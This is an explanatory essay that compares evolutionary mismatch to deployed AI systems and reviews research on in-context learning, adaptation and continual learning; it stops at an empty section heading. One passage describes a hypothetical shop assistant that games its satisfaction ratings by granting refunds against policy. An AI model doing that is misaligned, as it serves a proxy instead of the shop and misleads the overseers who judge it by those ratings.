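# Test-time and in-context adaptation as a remedy for mismatch in deployed AI systems

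## What mismatch is, and how an AI system can adapt after training

In biology, evolutionary mismatch occurs when natural selection favours a trait in an ancestral environment, the environment changes, and the trait begins to do harm. Something similar happens to AI systems. Training selects a system for competence in the conditions that its training material represents. After release, people give it documents, tools and rules that the training never included, and only some of its competence carries over. Developers can respond by training a new system or by letting the existing one adapt during use. It can take in new information from its input, keep notes from one task to the next, or go on changing its internal parameters. Biologists have long asked how much lost competence animals can recover by learning, and a similar question applies to AI systems that adapt in these ways.

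### Old environment, new environment, trait

*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) breaks a claim of mismatch into three parts: a trait (T), the environment in which it evolved (E1), and a different environment (E2). To demonstrate a mismatch, a researcher has to establish how T affected the organism in E1 and then show that T does relative harm in E2. T may have been neutral rather than useful in E1, as long as it does new damage in E2.

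They consider one case, that of aquatic insects, as secure as any scientific fact. The adults lay their eggs in water, which they find by the polarised light it reflects. Solar panels reflect polarised light too. In 2010 Horváth and colleagues measured the light coming off the panels and gave several insect species a choice of surfaces. The panels attracted the insects more strongly than water did, and the insects laid their eggs on the panels, where the eggs cannot survive. Here T is the attraction to polarised reflective surfaces, E1 is the ponds and E2 is the panels. The insects' eyes work normally, but flying toward polarised light was a good rule only while water was the main thing that polarised it.

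The same researchers found that white, non-polarising borders around the panels made them 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. Changing the panels in this way is one of several ways to end a mismatch that Lloyd and colleagues list. The organism can also accommodate by changing its behaviour, or it can evolve further. All of these have counterparts in AI. A developer can make the work resemble the training conditions, for example by converting files into a format that the model handles well. A developer can also retrain the model, or the model can accommodate by changing its behaviour without retraining, which is the remedy discussed here.

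A language model that answers customers' questions for a shop illustrates what E1, E2 and T are for an AI system. Training set the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, by changing them step by step toward values that scored better on the training material. The developers then compared several candidate models on tests and released the one that did best. Both steps are selection in the sense that they keep what performed well before. Suppose the training material described a refund window of 30 days, and the shop has since shortened it to 14. E1 is the training material and the tests, E2 is the shop as it now runs, and T is the habit of answering "30 days", which is now wrong even though the answer is as fluent as before.

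Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, draws the same parallel in the opposite direction, using machine learning theory to explain biology. On this account, natural selection is a learning algorithm, the history of selection is its training data, and novel environments are its test data. If past environments varied mostly in one respect, selection tunes the system to that kind of variation and leaves it poorly tuned to others, so errors appear when a new environment varies in one of those other respects.

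Frank also gives a reason to expect less trouble than this suggests. A nervous system might store the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or it might capture what snakes have in common, and only the latter helps with an unfamiliar snake. Statisticians traditionally expected a system with more adjustable parameters than its data required to memorise the data, including the noise. But machine-learning researchers found that very large systems often generalise better than smaller ones. Frank's extension of this finding to yeast and mammals is a prediction without new data. A large model may do well in new conditions without adapting, because training gave it a general solution. The benefit of adaptation during use is therefore only the improvement beyond what the trained model already achieves.

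Definitions of mismatch differ in how badly a trait must do. Lloyd and colleagues require only that it do worse in E2. Egeland (2024), in *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty*, proposes a stricter definition. Let W be the fitness of an individual with the trait, where a value below 1 means that the individual fails to replace itself. Mismatch is absolute when W was above 1 in the ancestral environment and is below 1 in the actual one. A trait that still brings large benefits does not qualify merely because it once brought slightly larger ones. Both definitions are useful for AI. A model that solved 90 tasks in 100 under training conditions and solves 80 in use is mismatched in the first sense, though a business may be quite happy with it. If it solves only 30, the business will probably stop using it, which is closer to absolute mismatch.

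Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, leaves harm out of the definition and counts as mismatch any change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effects for which selection favoured it. Mice in a place without cats are mismatched by this definition because their escape mechanisms are never used, even though the mice are better off. Egeland objects that a trait can also perform its function perfectly and still do harm. The human taste for sweet and salty food does exactly what selection shaped it to do, but it is harmful where such food is cheap and plentiful. For judging deployed systems, the definition has to include harm, so a mismatch here is a trait or skill that selection favoured in one environment and that performs badly in another.

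### Organisms learn, and most models in use stay as they are

The claim that animals have to live with the genes they inherited, whereas AI software can update itself, is wrong about both animals and software.

Animals and plants adjust to their surroundings within a lifetime. Biologists call it plasticity when one genotype produces different traits or behaviour in response to cues, and learning is one form of it. Cofnas discusses two kinds of camouflage, only one of which is plastic. Peppered moths in England were nearly all white with black spots, which hid them against lichen until factory smoke killed the lichen in the mid-1800s and exposed the dark bark. A moth cannot change its colouring to match. Smith's dwarf chameleon can, because it senses the colour of the surface under it and adjusts its skin. Plasticity has limits, however. Birds on remote islands often evolve to have no fear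 of mammals, and when rats or cats arrive, Lloyd and colleagues report, people often cannot train the birds to be afraid. Conservationists then have to remove the predators or breed more fearful birds.

Most deployed AI models run with frozen weights, so their parameters don't change no matter how many conversations they have. Even research on learning from experience often uses frozen weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark by the CLE Team, measures whether AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) improve over a series of professional assignments. All 17 configurations the team tested had frozen weights, so the agents had to store anything they learned outside the weights.

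The real differences between animals and models are practical. One is speed. A model can take in a forty-page manual in seconds, while an animal may need many trials to learn where the food is, although fully retraining a model can take months. Another difference, probably the largest, is copying. A developer can copy a corrected note or an updated set of weights to every running instance of a model the same day, whereas what a beetle learns is lost when it dies. Errors copy just as easily. People can also read a model's stored notes, correct a line and delete the rest. If an update goes badly, the developer can restore the old version or train again on different material, which is not possible for a lineage of animals.

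### When plasticity pays

The usual explanation for why not every trait is plastic, even though learning is useful, is that plasticity is an advantage only under three conditions. The environment must vary, because otherwise a fixed trait would do the same job with fewer resources. Cues must indicate fairly reliably which behaviour is right. The benefits of sensing and responding must also be at least as great as the burden of maintaining the machinery for them. *The evolution of neurosensation provides opportunities and constraints for phenotypic plasticity* points out that this machinery is itself heritable. Selection can therefore remove it where the burden outweighs the benefits.

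In 1998 DeWitt and colleagues distinguished the costs of plasticity from its limits. Plasticity has a cost when an organism that produces a trait plastically does worse than it would if it had the same trait from the start. It has a limit when the organism cannot produce the best version of the trait. The distinction applies fairly well to AI. The computing time and money used to read a long file before every answer are a cost. If a model reads the file and still cannot do what it describes, that is a limit, and spending more may not help.

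The condition about cues has the best experimental support. Dunlap and Stephens built a simple mathematical model whose key variable is how reliably a stimulus and an action go together with a consequence. They then placed populations of fruit flies in experimental worlds where they controlled that reliability. The University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL, 2014) reports that some populations evolved to learn better about odour than about colour, and others the reverse, as the model had predicted. The flies evolved to learn from the cues that had been reliable in their world, rather than to learn better in general.

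Caddy, Muñoz-Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles*, studied the reliability of cues within a single lifetime. Female seed beetles lay their eggs on beans, and their larvae survive better on beans without competitors. The researchers built a small arena with a patch of about 35 clean beans at the far side, behind 35 beans that already carried two to four eggs of a rival species. Each female went through the arena five times. Shortly before each run, some females encountered a few clean beans, which accurately signalled what lay ahead. Others encountered beans with more than ten rival eggs each, which was misleading, and another group encountered no beans.

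The females with accurate information learned the location of the clean patch faster and chose better places for their eggs. This helped offspring with poor genes survive, so natural selection against harmful gene variants was about 30% weaker in that treatment. The experiment did not run long enough for plasticity itself to evolve, so the evidence on that comes from the flies. But it does show how much animals with the same capacity to learn can gain or lose depending on the quality of their information.

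A cue can also be accurate but come too late. Schneider (2022), in *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity*, gives the example of plants that grow extra roots into a patch of soil rich in nitrate. This response is good unless the nitrate moves down through the soil faster than the roots grow, in which case the plant has used resources to grow roots in the wrong place. Whether a delay is harmful depends on how fast conditions change. A model that learns from a monthly summary of complaints has the same problem if the shop changes its rules every week.

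### Traits that resist mismatch

Some traits keep working in environments quite unlike the ones where they evolved. People shop on a budget and edit DNA with brains that evolved for neither. Egeland calls such traits mismatch resistant and asks how selection could produce them, since it acts only on the conditions ancestors met and so cannot adapt a lineage to novelty as such. But those conditions may have varied a great deal. A lineage that has lived through repeated climate changes has been selected for handling change, and Egeland expects this to favour flexible traits that work on many kinds of information. The immune system, for example, produces antibodies at random and keeps the ones that work, so it can respond to a parasite it has never met.

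Egeland treats resistance as a matter of degree. Whether a trait counts as resistant depends on how well it has done across all the environments its bearers have met since it evolved, so doing well in the current one is not enough. A good record gives some inductive support for expecting the trait to be useful again, but does not guarantee it.

The strength of that support depends on whether the next change resembles the earlier ones, which cannot be determined from the concept alone. Egeland also does not claim that any particular trait is mismatch resistant. Still, the idea suggests a testable prediction about AI. If training covers a wide variety of tasks, and the input usually indicates how to do them, then training should favour models that use their input over models that rely on memorised answers. An experiment described in the next section varies such conditions while training small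 transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models.

### A worked example

A little arithmetic makes the conditions easier to handle. Suppose that a system must pick the right behaviour again and again. A fixed policy always does what worked in training, and it succeeds whenever conditions are unchanged, which has probability *s*. An adaptive policy consults a cue and does what the cue indicates. It succeeds with probability *r*, the reliability of the cue, and it pays a cost *c* for consulting it. The average scores are:

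- Fixed policy: *s*
- Adaptive policy: *r* − *c*

If *r* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.05, the adaptive policy scores 0.75. When conditions are unchanged nine times in ten (*s* = 0.9), the fixed policy scores higher, 0.9 to 0.75. When they are unchanged only six times in ten (*s* = 0.6), the adaptive policy scores higher, 0.75 to 0.6. The two policies score the same at *s* = 0.75. These numbers are invented, but in general the same skill at adapting is a disadvantage in a stable environment and an advantage in a changeable one.

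In the simplest case, a system that weighs the cue against its expectations does no better than the better of the two policies, because it ends up following one of them. Suppose there are only two possible states, "unchanged" and "changed", and the cue is right 80% of the time in both. At *s* = 0.9, the probability of a false alarm is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and that of a true alarm is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When the cue signals change, the old conditions are therefore still more than twice as likely, and the system should carry on as before. At *s* = 0.6, these probabilities are 0.12 and 0.32, so the system should follow the cue.

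The cue can also change its meaning. For example, the shop might move its current rules to a new website while the assistant keeps consulting the old one, which fills up with expired offers. If reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the adaptive policy scores 0.35 at *s* = 0.6 and loses to the fixed one, although the environment is as changeable as it was when adapting was the better policy. With only two options, a system that knew about the reversal could do the opposite of what the cue indicates and be right 60% of the time, but after the 0.05 deduction for adapting it would score 0.55, still less than the fixed policy. To detect the reversal, the system would need some feedback on how its choices had turned out, and in many jobs such feedback is scarce.

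### Adaptation can be mismatched too

The fall in *r* is one case of a more general problem. The ability to adapt is a product of selection, like any other trait. It was shaped by cues that used to be reliable, and those cues can stop being reliable. If the fruit flies that evolved to learn from odour were moved to an environment where only colour matters, they would probably learn the wrong thing, or learn the right thing slowly.

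Cofnas distinguishes two ways a flexible trait can fail. The organism may misread its surroundings, as a chameleon would if a new kind of light made brown bark look green. Or it may read them correctly but respond in a way that no longer serves the trait's purpose, as a chameleon would if it matched the bark perfectly but its predator hunted by body heat. Better information helps only with the first kind of failure. The shop's assistant would misread its surroundings if it took an expired page for the current policy. It would respond wrongly if it found the current policy but applied it to an order placed under the old one.

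Mismatch can also lead to two opposite kinds of error. Pollack, Munson and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the ecological realism of evolutionary mismatch theory*, treat an animal facing something new as choosing whether to approach, avoid or ignore it. The animal may fall for a trap, or it may pass up something valuable. Similarly, an AI system that has learned to trust whatever appears in its input will do well until someone supplies a false document. A more suspicious system rejects that document but also rejects good corrections.

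Because good maternal care sheltered beetle offspring with poor genes, Caddy and colleagues infer that populations living only in predictable surroundings could accumulate hidden genetic defects, which would become apparent once the cues failed. This is a projection from a theoretical model fitted to the experimental data. AI systems may carry a similar risk, though this is only an analogy. If a good set of notes keeps compensating for a model's mistakes, its developers have less reason to notice them until the notes are missing or out of date.

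### One rule for four routes

There are several ways for an AI system to adapt after training, and *Continual Learning Exam* describes them with a single rule. Let θ stand for the model's weights and *m* for its stored state, meaning everything it retains outside the weights, such as notes, saved procedures and records of past work. The stored state belongs to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages its input and keeps its notes. Let *e* stand for experience: documents, results of actions, corrections, ratings. At step *n* an update procedure *U* produces the next version of the system:

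(θₙ₊₁, *m*ₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(θₙ, *m*ₙ, *e*ₙ)

Experience can change the weights, the stored state, or both. With frozen weights, the result is (θₙ, *m*ₙ₊₁), and everything the system carries forward is stored in *m*.

In-context learning is adaptation to information in the model's current input, without any change to the weights. For example, a customer pastes the new refund policy into the conversation and the model applies it. Strictly speaking, the rule doesn't have to change, since θ and *m* can both stay the same, and the adaptation is lost when the conversation ends.

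Retrieval and stored notes preserve the lesson for later conversations. The harness saves a note that the window is now 14 days and adds it to the input when the next customer asks. This changes *m*. It also depends on in-context learning, because a note helps only if the model can act on it when it appears in the input.

Test-time training updates a model's main weights, or in some versions a special adaptive memory, using a learning objective built from the problem at hand. For instance, a system given an unfamiliar type of puzzle and a few solved examples trains briefly on the examples before attempting the puzzle. The system often discards the update afterwards, in which case the training doesn't add to its long-term learning.

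Continual fine-tuning permanently changes a model's weights by repeatedly training it on new data or experience after release. The shop's developer might train the assistant every month on recent conversations that ended well. The new rule then takes up no space in the input, but later updates may damage earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

The remaining part of the rule, *U*, determines which experiences count, what to save and when to save it. *Continual Learning Exam* reports that in current agent products such as Claude Cowork and Codex, the agent can choose what to keep and reuse within predefined workflows. The procedure can itself improve. If the assistant saves the lesson "check the date on every policy page", it will handle later evidence better than the evidence that taught it the lesson. But *U* originally comes from design and training, so it can also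 be mismatched to the work the assistant is given. For example, a procedure that works well for a week of programming may save the wrong things from a week of customer complaints.

### Three tests of closing the gap

The claim that adaptation closes the gap between training and use could mean at least three things, and a system may achieve one without the others.

One measure of how well adaptation works on new tasks is the share of the performance gap it closes. Let *A* be the system's score under conditions like those of training, *B* its score in new conditions without adaptation, and *C* its score in the new conditions with adaptation. The share is then (*C* − *B*) / (*A* − *B*). With scores of 90, 60 and 75, adaptation closes half the gap. If the new tasks are harder than the old ones for everyone, part of the gap between *A* and *B* has nothing to do with mismatch. Comparing *C* with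 *B* on the same tasks is more reliable.

One success with a pasted document is little evidence of how an assistant will perform on its hundredth day of work. Over that time, it has to remember how to look up an order, which has not changed, and drop the 14-day rule when the shop goes back to 30 days. If it never discards anything, it will keep applying outdated rules, but if it readily overwrites what it knows, it will lose information that is still correct. The CLE Team notes that stored state gives an agent continuity in its work but does not establish that the agent gets better at it.

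**Pursuit of the intended goal.** Cofnas gives the example of the honeybee's dance, which sends other bees to a different place every day, but always to find nectar. Ideally, an adaptive AI system would also vary its behaviour with the circumstances while pursuing the same goal. But adaptation can instead pursue a proxy for the goal, as a sweet tooth does. Suppose the assistant learns from customers' satisfaction ratings and, because customers like refunds, begins to grant them after the refund window has closed. Its ratings rise, it remembers what it has learned, and it revises its approach whenever the ratings dip. Anyone who measured only the ratings would conclude that it had adapted well. To find out whether it still serves the shop, someone has to check the refunds against the policy, using a measure that the assistant does not learn from.

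## In-context learning: how it works and what limits its reach

Retrieval and stored notes both depend on in-context learning, so they share its limits. Those limits come mostly from training, which shapes which tasks a model can recognise in its input and how much it relies on that input.

### From text to answer with frozen weights

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between positions. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likens this step to looking things up in a memory by their content. From each token's vector the layer computes a query *q* (a request), a key *k* (an address) and a value *v* (the stored content). Position *i* then reads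 from each position *j* up to and including its own with the weight

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵣ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ᵣ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of a key and the sum runs over the same positions. The closer the match between request and address, the larger the share of that position's content in the result. The layer adds this weighted average to the vector at position *i*, transforms each vector separately, and passes them all to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

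The weight matrices that produce queries, keys and values stay fixed, but the vectors themselves depend on the input, so a new policy page changes the information available at later positions. When the shop's assistant is about to state the length of the refund window, the query at that position may match the key at "14" and raise the probability of "14". The weights also favour "30" because of training, and the answer depends on which influence is larger.

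Instructions, examples and observations all reach the model through its input. An instruction usually names a task that appeared in training, and examples demonstrate a task. An observation might be the error message from a failed order lookup, which the harness appends to the input for the next pass.

Examples can even do the work of a very short training run. Suppose that a hidden rule multiplies one number by 3 and another by 5 and adds the results. The input contains two examples, (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → 5, and then the question (2, 1). Gradient descent, the usual way of training weights, adjusts them in small steps that reduce the error. After one step from zero, its prediction for a new input *x* is

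(η / *n*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ ⟨*x*, *x*ᵢ⟩

Here *n* is the number of examples, η is the step size, and ⟨*x*, *x*ᵢ⟩ measures similarity by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The question has a similarity of 2 to one example and 1 to the other. With η = 2, the prediction is 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11, which is correct. Attention also scores examples by similarity and adds up their contents, so a simplified attention layer can compute this sum without changing any weight. Zhao's construction proves that such a network is possible, but not that trained models work this way.

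### Weighing the tasks learned in training

A common theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference over tasks. Training supplies a stock of tasks, each with a prior probability that reflects how common it was. The context makes some tasks more probable and others less so, and the prediction is an average over all of them:

*p*(*y* | *C*, *x*) = Σₜ *p*(*y* | *x*, *t*) *p*(*t* | *C*), where *p*(*t* | *C*) is proportional to *p*(*t*) *p*(*C* | *t*)

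In this formula, *C* is the context, *x* the new input, *y* the answer and *t* a task. The term *p*(*C* | *t*) measures how well task *t* fits the context. Zhao describes the inference as amortised, meaning that training has taught the model to approximate the result in an ordinary forward pass, without going through a list of tasks each time it is used.

Suppose the prior odds are 999 to 1 against the right task, and each example is twice as likely under the right task as under the alternatives. Each example then doubles the odds in favour of the right task, so after *n* examples they are 2ⁿ to 999. Ten examples bring them to 1,024 to 999, or about even, and twenty bring them to more than 1,000 to 1. But if the right task's prior probability is zero, it stays at zero no matter how many examples are given.

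The likelihood ratio reflects how reliable a cue is. It is 2 in this example, which corresponds to a yes-or-no cue that is right two times in three. A cue that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so five such cues provide as much evidence as ten with a ratio of 2. A cue that is right half the time has a ratio of 1 and provides no evidence. The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent, so it would overcount ten copies of one note, which provide no more evidence than a single copy.

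The value of an example, then, depends on which alternative rules it excludes. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with pairs of countries and cities. Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so they leave the answer for the USA open. Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul rule out capitals. In a similar test, two versions of the language model Qwen3 had to name the sport associated with a country. Their accuracy was 16% and 20% with eight ambiguous examples, and 56% and 60% with eight examples that identified the rule.

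Examples can also correct a misleading instruction. A speaker of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", while a model trained on a lot of computer code associates the word with undoing a change. In the theory of Tong and colleagues, consistently using one such instruction lowers the odds of the right task by a fixed factor, which enough good examples can outweigh. If every example comes with a different odd instruction, each one can lower the odds again, and the examples outweigh the instructions only if their evidence accumulates faster than the instructions lower the odds.

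In one experiment, Qwen3 received up to 50 additions written with the wrong sign. The probabilities it assigned to the correct digits stabilized as examples accumulated when the sign was always ×, but kept fluctuating even with many examples when the sign varied among ×, / and −. An assistant should therefore pick up a shop's strange label for its orders more easily if every employee uses the same label than if each uses a different one.

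### Training that favours context over stored answers

The Bayesian account describes what an ideal predictor would do with its context, but a real network may learn to ignore the context and answer from its weights. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, tested whether this depends on two conditions that favour plasticity in animals: a changeable environment and reliable cues. They varied each condition separately while training small four-layer transformers.

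In one task, the model received ten points from a sine curve, *A* sin(*x* + φ), and had to predict the curve's height at another position. To make the cues less reliable, the researchers added random noise to the heights in the input. To make the environment less stable, they changed *A* and φ more from one training step to the next. A parameter α set the stability, from 0 (a new curve at each step) to 1 (the same curve throughout).

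The other task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. Each character had a hidden label, 0 or 1. Along with the image to be labelled, the input contained two labelled images, one of which showed the same character. The model could copy the label from the matching example or recall it from its weights. The researchers controlled reliability by making the labels in the input correct with a probability between 0.5 and 1. They controlled stability by flipping some of the hidden labels at every training step. At α = 0.95, each label had a 2.5% chance of flipping per step.

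After 50,000 training steps, they gave each model inputs whose examples contradicted the current training environment. The prediction could then agree with the context or with the weights, and a preference score measured which:

*S* = *E*(weights) / (*E*(context) + *E*(weights))

*E* is the error of the prediction against each of the two possible answers. If the prediction is off by 0.1 from the answer that the context implies and by 0.9 from the answer stored in the model's weights, *S* is 0.9. An *S* near 1 means the model relies on context, and an *S* near 0 means it relies on its weights.

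Over 819 training runs, the results mostly followed the biological pattern. Models trained on the wave task relied almost entirely on their weights as the environment became fully stable, and on context when the environment was volatile and the cues were reliable. In the Omniglot task, label reliability largely determined the strategy while α was below 0.95, and the preference for context dropped sharply near full stability.

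In one exception, models kept using context even in a perfectly stable environment when the Omniglot labels in the input were always correct. Biologists would expect the opposite, because maintaining the machinery for plasticity takes resources. In the arithmetic of the previous section, a fixed policy in a perfectly stable environment scores 1, and an adaptive policy with perfect cues scores 1 minus a penalty for consulting them. If that penalty is close to zero for a transformer, the two policies score about the same. Ku and colleagues suggest that the model then keeps whichever strategy is easier to learn, and copying a label is much easier than memorising 1,623 of them.

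The course of training supports this explanation. To estimate how hard each strategy is to learn, the researchers added up a model's errors throughout training in an environment that strongly favoured that strategy. Using context was easier to learn in the Omniglot task and storing answers was easier in the wave task, and models began with the easier strategy in each. In stable Omniglot environments they later moved from using context to storing answers, while in the wave task at α = 0.8 they moved the other way. Cutting the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to 100 made memorising easier, and models then began by recalling labels instead of copying them from context.

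If a cue in the context has always pointed to the same answer, a model may stop depending on the cue and use a stored answer instead. The biologist Conrad Waddington saw a similar change in fruit flies. Heat caused some pupae to develop wings without a cross-vein, and after he had bred from these flies for generations, the trait appeared without the heat.

These experiments used tiny networks on two artificial tasks, and the score measures which source a model follows when the two conflict, not how well it can use either. If the result carries over to language models, how likely they are to use new information should vary by subject. For example, a model should be less likely to use a correction to something that stayed constant throughout its training than to use today's exchange rate.

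### Tasks that training did not include

A model that relies on context may still be limited to the tasks it was trained on. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this limit in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained each transformer on a fixed set of rules like the 3-and-5 rule above, but with eight input numbers and some noise. They then tested it on working out new rules from up to 16 examples.

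The researchers could calculate exactly what an ideal Bayesian predictor would do if it considered only the training rules. It averages them, giving each rule **w** a weight proportional to

exp(−Σⱼ (*y*ⱼ − **w** · **x**ⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The worse a rule fits the examples, the smaller its weight. They compared each network with this predictor and with ridge regression, a standard method that can find any rule of this kind and is optimal for the full range of new ones.

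With up to about 64 training rules, the networks behaved like the Bayesian average over those rules, doing very well on rules they had trained on and poorly on new ones. With more rules, they began to do better on new ones than that average could. A turning point came between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below it, further training on the same rules tied the networks more closely to those rules, whereas above it, further training made them more like ridge regression, even though the average over training rules would have given lower training error. The zero prior in the worked example therefore applies to an ideal predictor that knows only its training tasks, and real networks can do better on new tasks because they don't match that ideal.

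The new rules in that experiment came from the same range as the old ones. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a whole region of rules out of training. They represented each rule as a direction in ten-dimensional space, with similar rules pointing in similar directions. They trained only on directions within a certain angle of a central one, and their tests extended to nearly opposite directions, 175 degrees or more from the center.

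When the training region extended to less than about 120 degrees from the centre, the networks did well inside it and worse outside. When it extended further, they did equally well everywhere. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135 degrees. A Bayesian predictor restricted to the training region could not have done equally well everywhere, because its best guess always lies within that region. On familiar rules, however, the narrowly trained networks needed fewer examples than a general method, because they had fewer possibilities to distinguish.

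The 120-degree threshold makes the networks' generalization sound greater than it was. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120 degrees of a given one, so the networks had to generalize only to the remaining 6%. However, the threshold stayed near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where the remainder is 25%. In both cases every rule, old or new, was a weighted sum of the inputs. The networks learned a general method for this one family of rules. This is evidence that varied training can extend in-context learning, but it doesn't show that the extension reaches other families.

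Other kinds of change cause more trouble. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers largely failed when the relation between inputs and answers changed at test time, even after training on diverse tasks. Changes to the inputs can be just as damaging. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analysed a one-layer transformer that has to find the example with the same feature as the question. If the new features are at right angles to all those in training, every example gets the same attention score, so the trained weights cannot pick out the right answer even though it is in the input. The model then averages all the answers, and its error is as large as if it had guessed at random.

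### Unfamiliar tasks made of familiar steps

A task may be new as a whole while each of its steps is familiar. Tong and colleagues use this to get around the zero prior. Their theory accepts that a predictor limited to its training tasks can never select a new one, whatever the number of examples. But if a plan breaks the new task into steps that training did cover, the predictor has to recognise only one familiar step at a time. With *K* steps and *N* examples, the error of the final answer is at most

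Σₖ [βₖ exp(−αₖ*N*) + εₖ]

summed over the *K* steps. Here αₖ is the rate at which examples identify step *k*, βₖ measures how hard that step is to begin with, and εₖ is the difference between the actual model and the ideal predictor. More examples shrink the exponential term but not necessarily εₖ. Since the errors add up, one poor step can spoil the answer, and an unnecessarily long plan is a disadvantage.

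One experiment used arithmetic modulo 17, in which only the remainder after division by 17 counts. Small transformers were trained to add 1, double, and subtract 3. In that order, these operations turn *x* into 2*x* − 1, a task absent from training. With 64 examples, the error was about 97% when the model had to answer directly and 0.8% when it followed the three steps. The error was 90% with another correct three-step plan that included two unfamiliar steps, so writing out intermediate steps was not enough by itself.

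A larger model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, gave a similar result on seven-digit addition. It did better than when answering directly if it followed a plan made of operations it had practised, but worse if the plan still required seven-digit additions as intermediate steps.

In these experiments the researchers supplied the plan, and in the arithmetic test the examples also showed the result of every step. Someone who asks an AI agent to do an unfamiliar job usually has no plan to give, so the agent has to find one. The theory also assumes a finite list of tasks that can be distinguished by their examples, and nobody can write out such a list for a real language model. Still, the theory establishes that a model can perform a task that never appeared as a whole in its training.

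### Can imitation teach a model to keep learning?

Over twenty years in a new career, each concept a person acquires makes further ones learnable, so they do more than combine familiar steps. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a model with frozen weights cannot acquire the ability to learn this way by imitating a learner, however long its context.

Byrnes's main example is a deep Q-network, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error. It starts with random weights, and an update rule changes them millions of times until it plays well. Byrnes imagines training a transformer on a record of the program's moves throughout this improvement, then freezing the transformer's weights. The transformer may well play as well as the program did at the end of the record. But Byrnes thinks it would not go on improving for another ten million moves and find strategies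 that aren't in the record, though the program itself might.

The reason is that the imitator can represent only some hypotheses. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program would eventually identify the Q-network's update rule and run it. A transformer with frozen weights would have to reproduce in its activations what the Q-network achieves through millions of weight updates, each building on the last. Byrnes accepts that context can replace a few steps of training, as in the 3-and-5 example. But the only practical way to find out what millions of steps produce is to run them, and a system that does so is no longer learning by imitation.

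Byrnes also proposes a thought experiment in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training material and then put textbooks on the subject in its input. To understand eigenvectors, one has to understand matrices first, and the model would have to work through this whole chain of ideas in a single pass through its layers every time it produced a token. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the subject, but nobody has run the experiment.

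One reply is that models can build on what they write. Each token a model produces goes back in at the first layer, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to a million layer computations in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation and start from there on the next pass. Byrnes answers that the same weights have to interpret that explanation from scratch, just as they would a textbook. Writing does remove the limit on successive steps, but any new insight has to pass through text that the early layers can use quickly. Experiments are needed to find out how much understanding can pass this way, because it can't be determined from the number of layers.

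Critics also point to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions rather than for resembling a teacher. It could train a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to look for a better explanation when it has not understood. The longer the tasks in training, the more a model gains by learning during them, which fits Ku and colleagues' finding that changeable environments with reliable cues favour the use of context. Byrnes extends the argument to reinforcement learning, because the finished model would still have frozen weights. This extension is weaker than the original, since reinforcement learning does not require the model to reproduce any particular teacher's algorithm. But a critic who defended the reinforcement learning route conceded that it would be quite inefficient.

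There is little direct evidence on either side. One critic trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines, using runs of 50 steps, and the network kept learning up to step 100. Imitation can therefore teach a learning rule that works beyond the length of the demonstrations. But this rule needs only a count and an average for each machine, which is far from building new concepts.

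Byrnes reviewed several papers on transformers that supposedly learned to do reinforcement learning by imitation, and found no clear case of a student outperforming everything its teacher had shown it. A better test would be to stop recording the teacher halfway through its improvement, train the student on that record, and see whether the student improves beyond that point. A student that merely learns faster than its teacher may only be repeating strategies from the end of the record.

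Another critic agreed that context alone is insufficient when the weights are frozen, but expected that adding occasional fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning would be enough. Byrnes would count that as real continual learning, since the weights change, so his argument doesn't cover it. He doubts, though, that models in a closed loop could add useful new concepts to their own weights. The proposal's success depends on whether developers can choose good training material and avoid catastrophic forgetting, which are problems of continual fine-tuning.

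Researchers are similarly divided. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that researchers largely treat continual learning as a matter of managing context, the approach Byrnes objects to. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. These are forecasts from people who build such systems, and they do not specify whether the solution would leave the weights frozen.

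The dispute matters less for many deployed systems, because their tasks rely on concepts they already have. An assistant that has to apply a 14-day refund window, for example, knows what a refund and a deadline are. One critic suggested that even AI research may require few new concepts, because existing fields supply most of them. Byrnes's argument applies to environments that demand a long chain of unfamiliar concepts, each building on the last. Games with undisclosed rules, such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 test, fall in between, because a player has to discover how each game works but can describe what it finds in familiar terms.

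## Tests on unfamiliar games and invented rules

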